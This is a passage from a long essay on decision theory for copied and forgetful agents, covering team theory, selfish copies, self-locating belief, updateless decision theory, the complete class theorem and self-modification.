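### One payoff for the whole team

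The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of teams. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) quotes their definition of a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". Radner (2018) adds that the members have common beliefs, although they control different decisions and may have different information. Copies without indexical preferences fit this description closely, because they start with the same goal and beliefs and differ only in what they later learn and do.

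Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, states the team's problem formally. Each member i follows a rule βᵢ, which covers what to observe, what to tell the others and what to do with the resulting information. The team has one payoff, ω(β, s), which depends on everyone's rules together and on the state of the world s. It should choose the joint rule β that maximizes

Σ P(s) × ω(β, s).

This is the usual expected utility formula, with a joint rule in place of an act. If the team's preferences between lotteries over its results satisfy the four axioms, the team has a utility function, and its members don't need separate ones.

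Suppose two copies of a program run a firm's two shops, which share a van. Each shop has an urgent order half the time, independently of the other, and the copies can't communicate. Delivering an order earns the firm 10, but if both copies call the van, neither order arrives and the firm loses 6. If each copy calls whenever it has an order, the firm earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 6 = 3.5 on average. If the first copy calls whenever it has an order and the second never calls, the firm earns 5 on average. The copies are then maximizing expected utility as a team, though someone who watched only the second shop might conclude that the program didn't care about orders.

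The copies need serial numbers to divide the work like this. Without them, both must follow the same rule, and the best rule is to call with probability 10/13 when they have an order, which earns about 3.85.

If members want different things, Groves treats the organization as a game with several players. The head of a firm can then try to restore team behaviour through pay. The head can pay each employee a fixed amount plus a share of the firm's total profit, so that everyone earns more when the total rises. The head can also pay employees only if they make the right decision, but must then know what the right decision was. Groves also considers firms in which each division keeps its own profit and a manager may gain by sending the head false information. His main result is a set of payments that makes honesty and good decisions worthwhile for managers. Someone who writes a program's goal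 can avoid these incentive problems by giving every copy the same non-indexical goal.

### Taking one dollar or giving three

Now suppose that each copy wants money only for itself. Each can take $1 or give the other copy $3, and they choose separately. This table shows what one copy gets:

| | Other copy gives | Other copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| This copy gives | $3 | $0 |
| This copy takes | $4 | $1 |

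Before the copying, the agent cares equally about both future copies and plans for them to give, because each will then have $3. But after the copying, each copy gains a dollar by taking, whatever the other does. If the copies judge their acts only by what those acts cause, both take and each ends up with $1.

Neither copy has violated an axiom. Each ranks outcomes by its own money, maximizes its expected utility and chooses the act that is better in every case. The original agent's preferences satisfied the axioms too. The loss appears only when we consider the copies together, since both would be better off if both gave. As with the agent that always goes left, the first premise of the coherence argument doesn't rule out this loss.

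These copies agree about the facts but want different things, unlike the noon and night selves who trade tickets on X, who share a goal but disagree about the facts.

A dealer can make the loss larger. Before the copying, the agent would pay up to $2 per successor for a device that forces both copies to give. Suppose the dealer sells it one for $1.90 per successor, then offers to release each copy for 90 cents. A released copy can take its dollar, so it gains 10 cents by accepting, whatever the other copy does. Both accept, and each ends up with $1 − $1.90 − $0.90 = −$1.80, compared with $1 without the dealer. An agent that foresaw the second offer would buy only a device that nobody could switch off.

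Profit sharing also solves the problem if someone can enforce it. If the copies split all their money equally, both have a selfish reason to give, because giving earns the giver $1.50 and taking earns the taker only 50 cents.

### What one copy's choice indicates about the other

Evidential decision theory can lead selfish copies to give without enforcement. If two copies run the same deterministic program with the same inputs, they will make the same choice. The only possible results are $3 each and $1 each, so a copy that counts its choice as evidence about the other's will give. A causal reasoner agrees that the choices will match, but still takes, since its own choice doesn't affect the other copy's.

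A copy can have reason to give even if its choice is imperfect evidence of the other copy's choice. Let s be the probability that the other copy gives if this one gives, minus the probability that the other copy gives if this one takes. Giving costs this copy $1 and raises the amount it expects to receive by 3s dollars, so it should give if s is above 1/3.

Different experiences can reduce s. Suppose that copies that reason alike have a 90% chance of still doing so after each hour apart, and that they choose independently once they stop. After ten hours s is 0.35, and giving is still slightly better. After eleven hours it is 0.31, so both should take. If the gift were $100 instead of $3, they would continue to give for almost two days. Some differences in experience matter more than others. Two copies that have seen different weather will probably still make the same calculation, but a copy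 that has recently lost money by trusting someone may calculate differently from one that hasn't.

Evidential reasoning doesn't help if only one copy has a choice. A comment on *Where do selfish values come from?* describes a case in which one copy can choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist would want the copy with the choice to pick the 2 units, since it might become either copy. But after the copying, that copy knows the other has no decision to make, so its own generosity would not be evidence that it will benefit. It therefore takes the 1 unit.

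Shared concern works in both cases. Suppose each copy values a dollar for the other at w times a dollar for itself. If the choices are independent, it gives $3 instead of taking $1 when w is above 1/3. In the one-sided case, it gives when w is above 1/2. In the two-sided game, concern and evidence can also work together, and a copy prefers to give when

3s + 3w − sw > 1.

The small correction sw is needed because, if this copy's giving makes the other more likely to give, it also makes the other less likely to collect its own dollar. When s and w are both 0.2, neither is enough alone, but together they are. So the copies can avoid this particular loss without being a perfect team. If the gift were only slightly larger than the amount they could take, they would need to care about each other almost as much as themselves or nearly always make the same choice.

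### Probabilities over places in one world

Copies that care about each other raise a different problem for expected utility. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Wei Dai (2009) argues that the independence axiom doesn't make sense when the probabilities concern where an agent is rather than what the world is like.

When an agent compares A with B, it can sensibly ignore a third option, C, if A and C would happen in different possible worlds, because only one of those worlds is real. But if A happens in one room and C in another room of the same world, both are real and may affect each other. For instance, suppose each room has a button that adds $150 to a shared account, but only the first press in either room counts. The value of pressing the button in one room then depends on what happens in the other.

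The agent's preferences can also link the rooms. In Wei Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and it is equally likely to be A or B.

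| Button both press | Original gets | Clone gets | Chance that at least one is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vaccine A | Vaccine A | 50% |
| B | Vaccine B | Vaccine B | 50% |
| C | Vaccine A | Vaccine B | 100% |

You should press C. But if you describe only what happens to you, C gives you an even chance of getting vaccine A or B. You have no preference between A and B, so independence implies that C is no better than either. You seem to violate independence for the same reason as the mother who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child. But here both results happen, because one copy of you gets A and the other gets B.

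Wei Dai concludes that "I get vaccine A" can't have a utility of its own, since its value depends on what the other person gets. He considers describing outcomes for the whole world instead. Pressing A then means "both of us get vaccine A" whichever room you are in, so the probability of being the original no longer matters.

This reply successfully defends expected utility for copies that share a goal. "Both get vaccine A" and "both get vaccine B" are each worth 0.5, and an even lottery between them is also worth 0.5. Pressing C leads to a different outcome, worth 1, so preferring it doesn't violate independence. A commenter on the post objects that if an agent's possible states interact, the agent has represented them incorrectly. The vaccine example supports this, since the violation disappears when we describe the outcomes fully.

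However, the reply assigns these values to policies. Pressing A leads to "both get vaccine A" only if the other person presses A too. Another commenter therefore proposes comparing whole strategies and requiring the agent to act the same way in situations it can't tell apart.

We can still calculate the expected utility of a single press if we hold the other person's policy fixed, but the result then depends on the probability that you are the original, which drops out when we compare policies that both people follow. Suppose the other person will press C and you consider pressing A. If you are the original, the clone gets vaccine B, and one of you is certain to be protected. If you are the clone, both of you get vaccine A, and the chance that anyone is protected is only 50%. If you are equally likely to be either, pressing A is worth 0.75, compared with 1 for pressing C. This is an ordinary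 expected utility calculation with whole-world outcomes.

Checking single presses can also leave both people with a worse policy. If each tosses a coin to choose between A and B, the chance that at least one is protected is 75%. When the other person does this, every button is worth 0.75, so neither has a reason to change. They can see that pressing C in both rooms is better only by comparing policies.

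If each person wants only their own protection, all three buttons are worth 0.5, and Wei Dai's problem doesn't arise. The utility of "I get vaccine A" then doesn't depend on what happens in the other room, so the probability of being the original works like any other probability. Expected utility applies to each person separately, but it doesn't provide a utility function for the two of them together, so they can both lose, as in the giving game.

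### What a copy should believe about which one it is

Selfish copies therefore need probabilities about who they are. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* gives an example in which the choice depends on these probabilities. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a safe base on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. It has created a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, with exactly the same experiences, and the duplicate is reading the message too. If the duplicate does not surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force's messages are always true.

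Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think it 50% likely that he is the duplicate, and should surrender if he fears torture more than he wants to carry out his plan. The 50% follows from a principle of indifference: if two people in the same world are in states they can't tell apart, each should think they are equally likely to be either one.

The argument for this principle adds a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers toss the coin and duplicate him whatever the result. When Al wakes, he should still give heads 10%, and he should do the same if he learns that he is Al. "Tails and Al" is therefore nine times as likely as "heads and Al". Elga claims that he should also give heads 10% if he learns that either it landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. That makes "tails and duplicate" nine times as likely as "heads and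 Al" too. The two tails cases are then equally likely, and since tails has a total probability of 90%, each gets 45%. "Heads and Al" gets a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al should therefore be 50% confident that he is Al.

Elga defends the third judgment, the controversial one, by imagining that only Al wakes if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. He thinks that whoever wakes has learned nothing relevant to the coin. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, replies that this person has learned that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no good basis for a precise probability that he is Al, he may no longer have a good basis for a precise probability that the coin landed heads.

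Weatherson compares this to a man who rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. A friend who knows nothing about horses hears that he won the bet. She now knows he rolled a 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so she may no longer be able to say that the chance of a 2 is exactly one in six. Weatherson thinks symmetry requires Al to treat the two possibilities alike, but Al could do that by giving both the same range, such as 20% to 80%, instead of exactly 50%. Weatherson also points out that with infinitely many duplicates, indifference would make the probability of being any particular one zero, although the probability of being one of them would be 1.

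This disagreement affects whether a copy has complete preferences. Suppose Dr. Evil gives utility 60 to carrying out his plan, −100 to torture and 0 to surrender. At a 50% chance of being the duplicate, refusing is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20, so he should surrender. If he instead has a range of probabilities from 20% to 80%, the value of refusing ranges from 28 to −68. Under one common rule for such ranges, he prefers neither option. A selfish copy could then violate completeness because it doesn't know who it is, even if its preferences between known outcomes are complete.

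The threat depends on Dr. Evil's fear for himself. If he wanted only to destroy the Earth, he should refuse unless he was certain he was the duplicate, since surrendering as the duplicate would do nothing for his plan. If he objected equally to anyone's torture, he and the duplicate could compare both surrendering with both refusing, without needing to know which of them was the duplicate.

Elga is uncomfortable with what his conclusion implies. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by creating hundreds of brains in the same mental state as his, all facing torture if they surrendered. The Defense Force could respond with thousands more, and he could then create millions. So someone who can copy a selfish agent may be able to change its best choice repeatedly without changing what it wants or giving it anything. Dr. Evil would have reason to prevent this before receiving the message, when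 he is certain who he is and doesn't care about duplicates.

### Giving up the preference before the copying

An agent that expects to make copies of itself may therefore want to change its own goal. Wei Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends directly on what it perceives. An example is an agent that maximizes a reward signal it receives.
- Its utility depends on the state of the world and contains a fixed, detailed description of the individual it cares about.
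- Its utility also depends on the state of the world, but changes as it learns. It starts by caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about those who have not made the same observation.

Wei Dai argues that only the fixed description gives the agent no reason to rewrite its values. Agents of the other two kinds will sometimes want their later selves to act on different values. In the one-sided choice between 1 unit and 2 units, for example, the egoist would rather change its values before the copying than become a copy that takes the 1 unit.

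Whether the copies cooperate depends on when the agent fixes its goal. Suppose an agent with the changing goal copies itself, and the copies then wake in rooms with different numbers. If the agent fixes its goal before copying, both copies inherit a goal that covers everyone who shared its observations up to then, including both of them, so they give each other $3. If each copy instead fixes its goal after seeing its room number, each stays selfish permanently.

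The agent may want to make the change even if it cares only about the original. If neither copy can tell which one it is, both must follow the same rule, and the original gets $3 if both give but only $1 if both take. If the copies could tell which one they were, the agent would prefer that the clone give and the original take, which would get the original $4 and the clone nothing.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, analysed a similar problem for one person over time. Someone may care more about drinking champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, or because the day is near. Only the second reason changes in strength as the day approaches. A preference that depends on distance from now is indexical, since "now" keeps moving. A preference for a particular date is more like a preference for the copy with a particular serial number, which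 both copies can share.

Strotz found that people who discount future events by how far away they are can follow their plans only if they discount at a constant rate. If each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as it is in 1957. He called this the harmony case.

A constant discount rate works over time because the relative weight of any two later dates stays the same as time passes. Two selfish copies have no similar solution, because each puts itself first. If each values the other's dollar at 90 cents of its own, the first weighs their dollars 1 to 0.9 and the second weighs them 0.9 to 1. They agree only if each cares about the other as much as about itself, or if both assign the same fixed weight to each serial number.

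Strotz's two remedies still apply. The agent can bind its successors by changing their goal before they exist, or it can plan around what they will do. For example, if it could earn $2 by remaining a single agent, it should refuse to make a copy, because it expects two selfish causal reasoners to end up with $1 each, even though they could have had $3 each. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* finds that people with changing tastes can reduce their exposure to Dutch books by making plans that they do not revise.

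It doesn't follow that rationality requires the change. Wei Dai points out that people may judge their values in a way that a simple AI design would not. A person could lock in their present selfish values, or decide that becoming selfish was a mistake and return to their earlier ones. Going back to before their first observation would leave them with no selfishness. They could also let their values keep changing because they want to keep making decisions in a way that feels human. In 2023 he still listed the inconsistency of indexical values among the open problems of decision theory.

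DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, doubts that agents need to be consistent over time. He builds on Hedden's view that a person at different times is not a single decision-maker. On this view, a copy that takes the dollar is not irrational merely because the earlier agent planned otherwise. The earlier agent still has a practical reason to change its goal, since it cares about both successors and can affect what they do. Once the selfish copies exist, neither has the same reason to change its goal on its own. If only one starts to care equally about both, it gives but gets nothing, while the other gets $4.

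## Choosing one policy in advance, and whether it must maximize expected utility

An agent can keep its successors to its plan by rewriting its goal before copying itself, or by keeping its goal and choosing updatelessly. At each decision point, an updateless agent works out which policy had the highest expected utility at the start and does what that policy prescribes there. An updateless driver continues with probability 2/3 at every exit and doesn't need to estimate the probability of being at the first one. Unlike a resolute chooser, the driver doesn't need to have made the plan in the bar or to remember it, as long as they can reconstruct the problem they faced there.

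### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates it with counterfactual mugging. A being that perfectly predicts the agent's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10, and if it lands tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has just seen heads can only lose by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays.

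The theory has two versions. Both calculate expected utility from the agent's starting beliefs, its prior:

- UDT 1.0 responds to an observation o with the action a that maximizes E(u | my response to o is a).
- UDT 1.1 follows the policy π that maximizes E(u | my policy is π).

An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, because a policy may prescribe different actions after different observations. But its observations don't change the probabilities it uses to compare policies.

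Wei Dai introduced UDT 1.1 in 2010 because an agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself, like the agent that always goes left. Suppose an experimenter offers an agent a red button and a green one, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and offers the buttons again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent using UDT 1.0 presses red if it thinks the probability that it presses green in the other round is less than 1/3. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green both times. If the experimenter didn't mention the round, the agent would observe the same thing both times, and would press green under UDT 1.0 too.

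Demski and colleagues count memory as part of an observation. Two decision points that the agent can't tell apart therefore share an observation and get the same response, as in a decision tree with information sets. Whether one agent forgets or several copies act, UDT 1.1 then selects the ex ante optimal policy if it can find it, but finding it is often intractable. For the driver, "continue with probability 2/3" has to count as an available action.

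### Deciding without a belief about which copy one is

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, applies the same idea to copies. In his version of Sleeping Beauty, someone offers Beauty a coupon at every waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose Beauty puts all her money into some cause. On Sunday, she can see that buying at price x every time is worth

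½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares about something else, the price may change:

| What Beauty cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A cause that receives all the money | £2/3 |
| The total welfare of everyone who wakes | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of everyone who wakes | £1/2 |
| Herself, with nothing at stake if only another copy exists | £2/3 |
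| Herself, counting whoever wakes after heads as herself | £1/2 |

The last two rows describe versions of the experiment that create one or two people instead of waking one person once or twice. They use different definitions of selfishness for cases where a copy might have existed in one's place. Armstrong thinks this shows that selfishness is not a stable concept. If the average in the third row includes one person outside the experiment, the highest price becomes £4/7, and it approaches £2/3 as the number of outsiders grows.

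These prices look like the bets of thirders and halfers, but here they come from Beauty's values instead of her confidence in tails. Armstrong concludes that the Sleeping Beauty Dutch books depend on unstated assumptions about how much Beauty, at each waking, cares about her other wakings.

Copies that are not exactly alike can't assume that they will choose alike. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory relies instead on what he calls self-confirming linkings. A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions a group of agents might make, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads them to make it true. For example, if two identical copies playing the giving game believe that they will choose alike, both give, which confirms the belief. If they believe that they will choose differently, they reason in the same way from that belief and so choose alike, which proves it false. An agent that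 follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximizes expected utility. Armstrong claims only that following the theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory. The theory also needs an agreed way to divide those gains when the agents want different things.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, arrives at a similar rule from a dispute about commitment. In one case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, all within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Each additional piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. Some philosophers excuse expected utility theory for this loss because Eve would do well if she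 could bind herself in advance. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, so her success there doesn't excuse the loss here.

He suggests that an agent should do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy S is

Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic(w : S) is the agent's initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that it follows S, and iu(w) is the initial utility of w. The supposition can be causal or evidential. A strategy assigns an act to each combination of beliefs, utilities and options the agent might have. It therefore can't treat the driver's two exits differently if the driver has the same beliefs and options at both.

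An agent that has forgotten its initial beliefs can't apply this formula. Meacham offers a variant for a different reason, but it would help here because it uses the agent's present utilities and averages over what the agent now thinks its initial beliefs might have been.

Another variant coordinates different agents. Each agent finds the assignment of strategies to every possible agent that is best by its own utilities, then follows the strategy assigned to it. For copies with a shared goal, this amounts to choosing a policy for the team. Selfish copies that can tell themselves apart would still disagree. In the giving game, each would judge it best to take while the other gives, so both would take. Meacham does not discuss this case, but it follows from his formula.

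### A single choice has no other choice to conflict with

All these theories assume that the agent ranks policies by expected utility, but the usual coherence arguments offer little support for that assumption. A money pump exploits inconsistency between an agent's choices, and an agent that chooses its whole policy at once makes only one choice.

The agent's separate actions may well look incoherent. Someone who sees it pay $10 after heads and get nothing in return may doubt that it wants money. We could ask what the agent would choose from shorter lists of policies and check whether its answers are consistent, but it doesn't face those lists. On this view, arguments for expected utility assume the separate choices that updateless choice was meant to replace.

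The same thought removes a reason to accept independence. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of agency, rejects the axiom on behalf of agents that care about fairness. He describes a couple who must live in the same city. Bob may get a job in California. If he doesn't, they will move to Atlanta, which Alice prefers, or Boston, which Bob prefers. To put numbers on the example, suppose their utilities are as follows:

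| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose also that the couple follows a rule of the kind Garrabrant favours and maximizes the product of their expected utilities. If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, they choose Boston, since 2 × 4 = 8 is more than 3 × 2 = 6. Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of getting the California job. The plan "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" gives Alice an expected utility of 2.2 and Bob 6.8, a product of 14.96. With Boston as the fallback, Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 7.2, a product of only 14.4, so they choose Atlanta as the fallback.

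This violates independence, because an 80% chance of California reverses the couple's preference between the other two cities. If the job falls through, a dealer might ask them to pay a penny to switch to Boston. They refuse because they had a chance at California, just as Machina's mother refuses to toss her coin again because Bob has had his chance. If they had forgotten that chance, they would pay.

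### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky appealed to, offers a way to argue for expected utility from a single choice instead of a series of choices. *Complete Class* (Demski 2018) explains the theorem for a finite number of possible worlds and actions.

Suppose there are two possible worlds and three actions, whose values in the two worlds are (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). No action dominates another, because in any pair each action is worse in one of the worlds. But an agent could toss a fair coin to choose between the last two and get 5.5 on average in each world, which dominates (2, 2).

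The agent now has a reason not to choose (2, 2), and maximizing expected utility also rules it out. If the first world has probability π, the last two actions have expected utilities 10 − 9π and 1 + 9π. At least one of these is 5.5 or more for any π, so (2, 2), whose expected utility is always 2, is not optimal under any prior.

The general proof has four steps:

1. Represent each policy by a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in the different worlds.
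2. If the agent can randomize between any two policies, every point on the line between them is also attainable. This makes the set of attainable points convex.
3. Take an undominated policy. The region of points that would dominate it contains no attainable point.
4. Two convex sets that don't overlap can be separated by a flat surface. The direction at right angles to this surface gives a weight for each world. No weight is negative, and after scaling they add up to 1, so they can serve as a prior. Of all attainable policies, the chosen one has the highest weighted sum.

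So every undominated policy maximizes expected utility under some prior. Conversely, if a policy maximizes expected utility under a prior that gives every world a positive probability, no other policy dominates it.

The prior that makes an undominated policy best may have to assign zero probability to a world that could be real. In a comment on *Complete Class*, jessicata gives the example of someone who must state the probability that a coin will land heads and is penalized by the squared error. Always answering 0 is undominated, because every other answer does worse if the coin lands tails, but it is the best answer only for someone certain of tails. Demski accepted the correction.

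The theorem places no further limits on the prior. In counterfactual mugging, paying yields −10 after heads and 100 after tails, while refusing yields 0 in both cases, so neither policy dominates the other. Paying is better if the probability of heads is below 10/11, and refusing is better if it is above. To show that refusing is a mistake, one has to assume as well that the agent believes the coin is fair.

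The theorem also applies to only one problem at a time. Demski points out that the "worlds" can be people, with the weights measuring how much each person counts. The couple's plans then each fit the theorem, but only with different weights. Strictly preferring Boston to Atlanta requires giving Bob more than a third of the total weight, while strictly preferring Atlanta as the fallback from California requires giving him less than a third. As jessicata also objects, finding weights for a finished choice rationalizes the choice and need not describe how the agent made it, and Demski basically agrees. The theorem thus answers part of the single-choice argument, since even one choice must fit some prior to be undominated, but the agent need not use the same weights in its next problem.

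### Two copies without a shared coin

The second step of the proof assumes that the agent can toss a coin to choose a policy and then follow that policy throughout. A forgetful agent may forget the result of the toss, and copies may be unable to share it. The following example, which *Complete Class* does not discuss, shows that the conclusion can then be false.

Two indistinguishable copies of a program each choose a or b. They share a goal, but they can't communicate or tell whether they are in World 1 or World 2. In World 1, they get a payoff of 1 if both choose a. In World 2, they get a payoff of 1 if both choose b. In all other cases, they get 0.

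Both copies must follow the same rule. If each independently chooses a with probability q, the policy yields q² in World 1 and (1 − q)² in World 2. With q = 1/2, it yields 1/4 in each world. No available policy dominates this one, because raising q reduces the result in World 2 and lowering q reduces the result in World 1.

Yet no prior makes it the best policy. If World 1 has probability π, the copies' expected utility is

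πq² + (1 − π)(1 − q)².

At q = 1/2, this is 1/4 for every π. If both choose a for certain, they get π, and if both choose b for certain, they get 1 − π. One of these is always at least 1/2. The set of attainable points curves below the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so it isn't convex and the proof doesn't apply.

If the copies share a fair coin and both choose a on heads and b on tails, they get (1/2, 1/2), which dominates (1/4, 1/4). By changing the coin's bias, they can reach every point on the straight line. The theorem then holds again, and the new policy maximizes expected utility under a prior of 1/2 for each world.

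Giving the copies serial numbers would not have the same effect as the coin. If the numbered copies choose a with probabilities q₁ and q₂, they get q₁q₂ in World 1 and (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) in World 2. The square roots of these two values never add up to more than 1, so (1/4, 1/4) is still undominated. The example also works for one agent that chooses twice and forgets its first choice. With perfect recall, the agent could toss a coin at the start and remember the result, so the difficulty comes from imperfect recall.

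The driver needed independent draws at the two exits, whereas these copies need a shared one. An agent can have both if it generates a random number before it is copied, gives that number to every copy, and lets each copy make further draws of its own. The shared number has to survive any loss of memory. This is often easy to arrange, but it is still a form of memory.

The example gives an agent with a prior no reason to stop using it. Such an agent would choose a both times or b both times, depending on which world it considered more likely, and either would do if it considered them equally likely. But an agent without a prior might choose q = 1/2 because this gives the best guaranteed result, 1/4 in either world. Dominance alone doesn't rule out this choice, so it doesn't require every agent to act as if it had a prior.

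### Choosing a successor that would act alike

The complete class theorem also starts from utilities within each world. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) objects that this assumes much of what a coherence theorem is supposed to prove, and offers a different theorem in which a leader must appoint a successor, who will then face one of several scenarios. Each scenario is a list of actions, and each action leads to a lottery over outcomes.

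The theorem assumes that the leader is a consequentialist, meaning that its choice depends only on the lotteries available, and that it is reflectively stable. Roughly, a reflectively stable leader that can appoint someone who would get the same results as it would in every scenario chooses a result equivalent to appointing that person. A consequentialist is reflectively stable if and only if it maximizes expected utility.

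The proof uses pairs of succession problems that offer the same lotteries but put the successor who would act like the leader in different places. A consequentialist leader has to choose the same lottery in both problems, and only an expected utility maximizer can always do this and still get the result that stability requires.

Garrabrant's couple fails the test. When they face an 80% chance of California, they would rather appoint someone who picks Atlanta afterwards, but they would pick Boston themselves if Atlanta and Boston were the only options. They can reply, as Machina does, by rejecting consequentialism and letting Bob's lost chance affect the later choice. But a successor who doesn't know how the choice arose can respond only to the available options, unless it has a standing instruction to do otherwise.

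Copying creates a gap in this theorem too. In the theorem, each successor acts once and alone. It therefore doesn't cover a successor that meets the same scenario twice, or two successors whose actions combine. Applying it to the driver or to the two copies would require treating each complete policy as a single action.

### Which starting beliefs, and what the agent can learn

Updateless choice depends heavily on the starting point from which the agent evaluates policies. Meacham considers an agent that knows a coin landed heads but will forget this before it can bet. If the starting point is when the agent knows the result, the best policy is to always bet on heads. If the starting point is before the toss, that policy is no better than always betting on tails. Updateless choice doesn't recover lost information, so the agent can follow the better-informed policy when it bets only if its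 program or notes preserve the starting point at which it knew the result.

Meacham admits that using an agent's first beliefs seems arbitrary. He prefers the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a LessWrong essay, notes that updateless decision theorists disagree about how far back to go. Some would go back to before the agent existed, in case others studied its code when deciding whether to build it. The essay argues that going back that far would greatly amplify any error in the prior. If the agent also keeps to its early beliefs about mathematics, one early mistake could make it follow a bad strategy forever.

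Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a milder case. The being in counterfactual mugging returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the being would have paid the agent $10,000 a week instead. An updateless agent that considers the first deal good pays every week forever, even though it has long known that it lost the toss.

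An updateless agent may also fail to do what the theory recommends in textbook problems. Suppose its prior gives a 50% chance to an imaginary Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having a policy of ordinary updating. On Earth, the policy of paying in counterfactual mugging is worth $45. If the lizards' reward is more than $45, the agent refuses to pay, even after it learns that it lives on Earth. Agents that need to learn usually start with broad priors, which can contain many such worlds.

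Updateless agents can still learn. In a version of counterfactual mugging by Demski and colleagues, the coin has an unknown bias and the agent watches some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent uses them to estimate the bias and pays only if it estimates the probability of heads to be below 10/11. If the predictor instead responds to how often the agent would pay across all the sequences of practice tosses it might have seen, the agent ignores the tosses and always pays. An updateless agent behaves as if it had updated unless its choice in one possible situation affects the results in another.

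Its own values can create such a connection. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes a case in which people build a machine to learn whether they value puppies or rainbows, which are equally likely. A world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and a world full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. In one version, each possible set of values applies only to the world where people hold it, while in another it applies equally to both worlds.

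| Policy | Values cover their own world | Values cover both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Find out what people value and make that | 95 | 95 |

In the second version, an updateless machine makes rainbows even when it can easily see that people value puppies. Demski suggests that the two hypotheses should bargain, starting from what each would get if the machine updated. The machine maximizes the product of their gains over that starting point. Here neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the machine acts on what it learns.

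By the complete class theorem, this policy still maximizes expected utility under some prior. A calculation shows that the prior must give puppies a probability of 10/19 instead of the actual 1/2. Under that prior, though, always making rainbows is equally good, so the prior alone doesn't explain the choice. A commenter on the essay thinks the machine should make rainbows if people's values cover both worlds equally. Demski replies that the probabilities represent uncertainty about what people want, and that always making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe if they want puppies.

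### Would the agent keep its policy?

Demski knew of no proof that an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged when writing *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, but *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, sketches several. In that paper, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with them isn't motivated to change them. The paper compares each self-modifying policy with its effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

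Policy fairness is the only assumption needed to show that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It holds when any two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility, which rules out an environment that rewards or punishes the agent for how it thinks. Any self-modifying policy is then worth exactly as much as its effective policy, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself, though it may be indifferent.

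Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent can't foresee every situation, and it has to trust its future reasoning before knowing its conclusions.

UDT 1.0 makes each decision separately, which is more realistic, but it can fall into the trap with the two buttons. One theorem excludes such traps by assumption. It requires that whenever another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. An agent that presses red twice violates this condition, because pressing green twice is better overall but changing only one press looks worse. With this condition and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues admit that the result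 relies too heavily on this assumption.

Their main theorem for UDT 1.0 replaces these conditions with five others:

- Each self-modification changes the response to one other observation and can't force further self-modifications.
- Changing a response is worth the same as behaving identically on the outside while already having that response.
- The agent expects its best choice at another point, whatever it turns out to be, to do at least as well as the best combination it can now identify.
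- The action that looks best at the other point by itself is also the one that fits best with the agent's action here.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions this will lead to.

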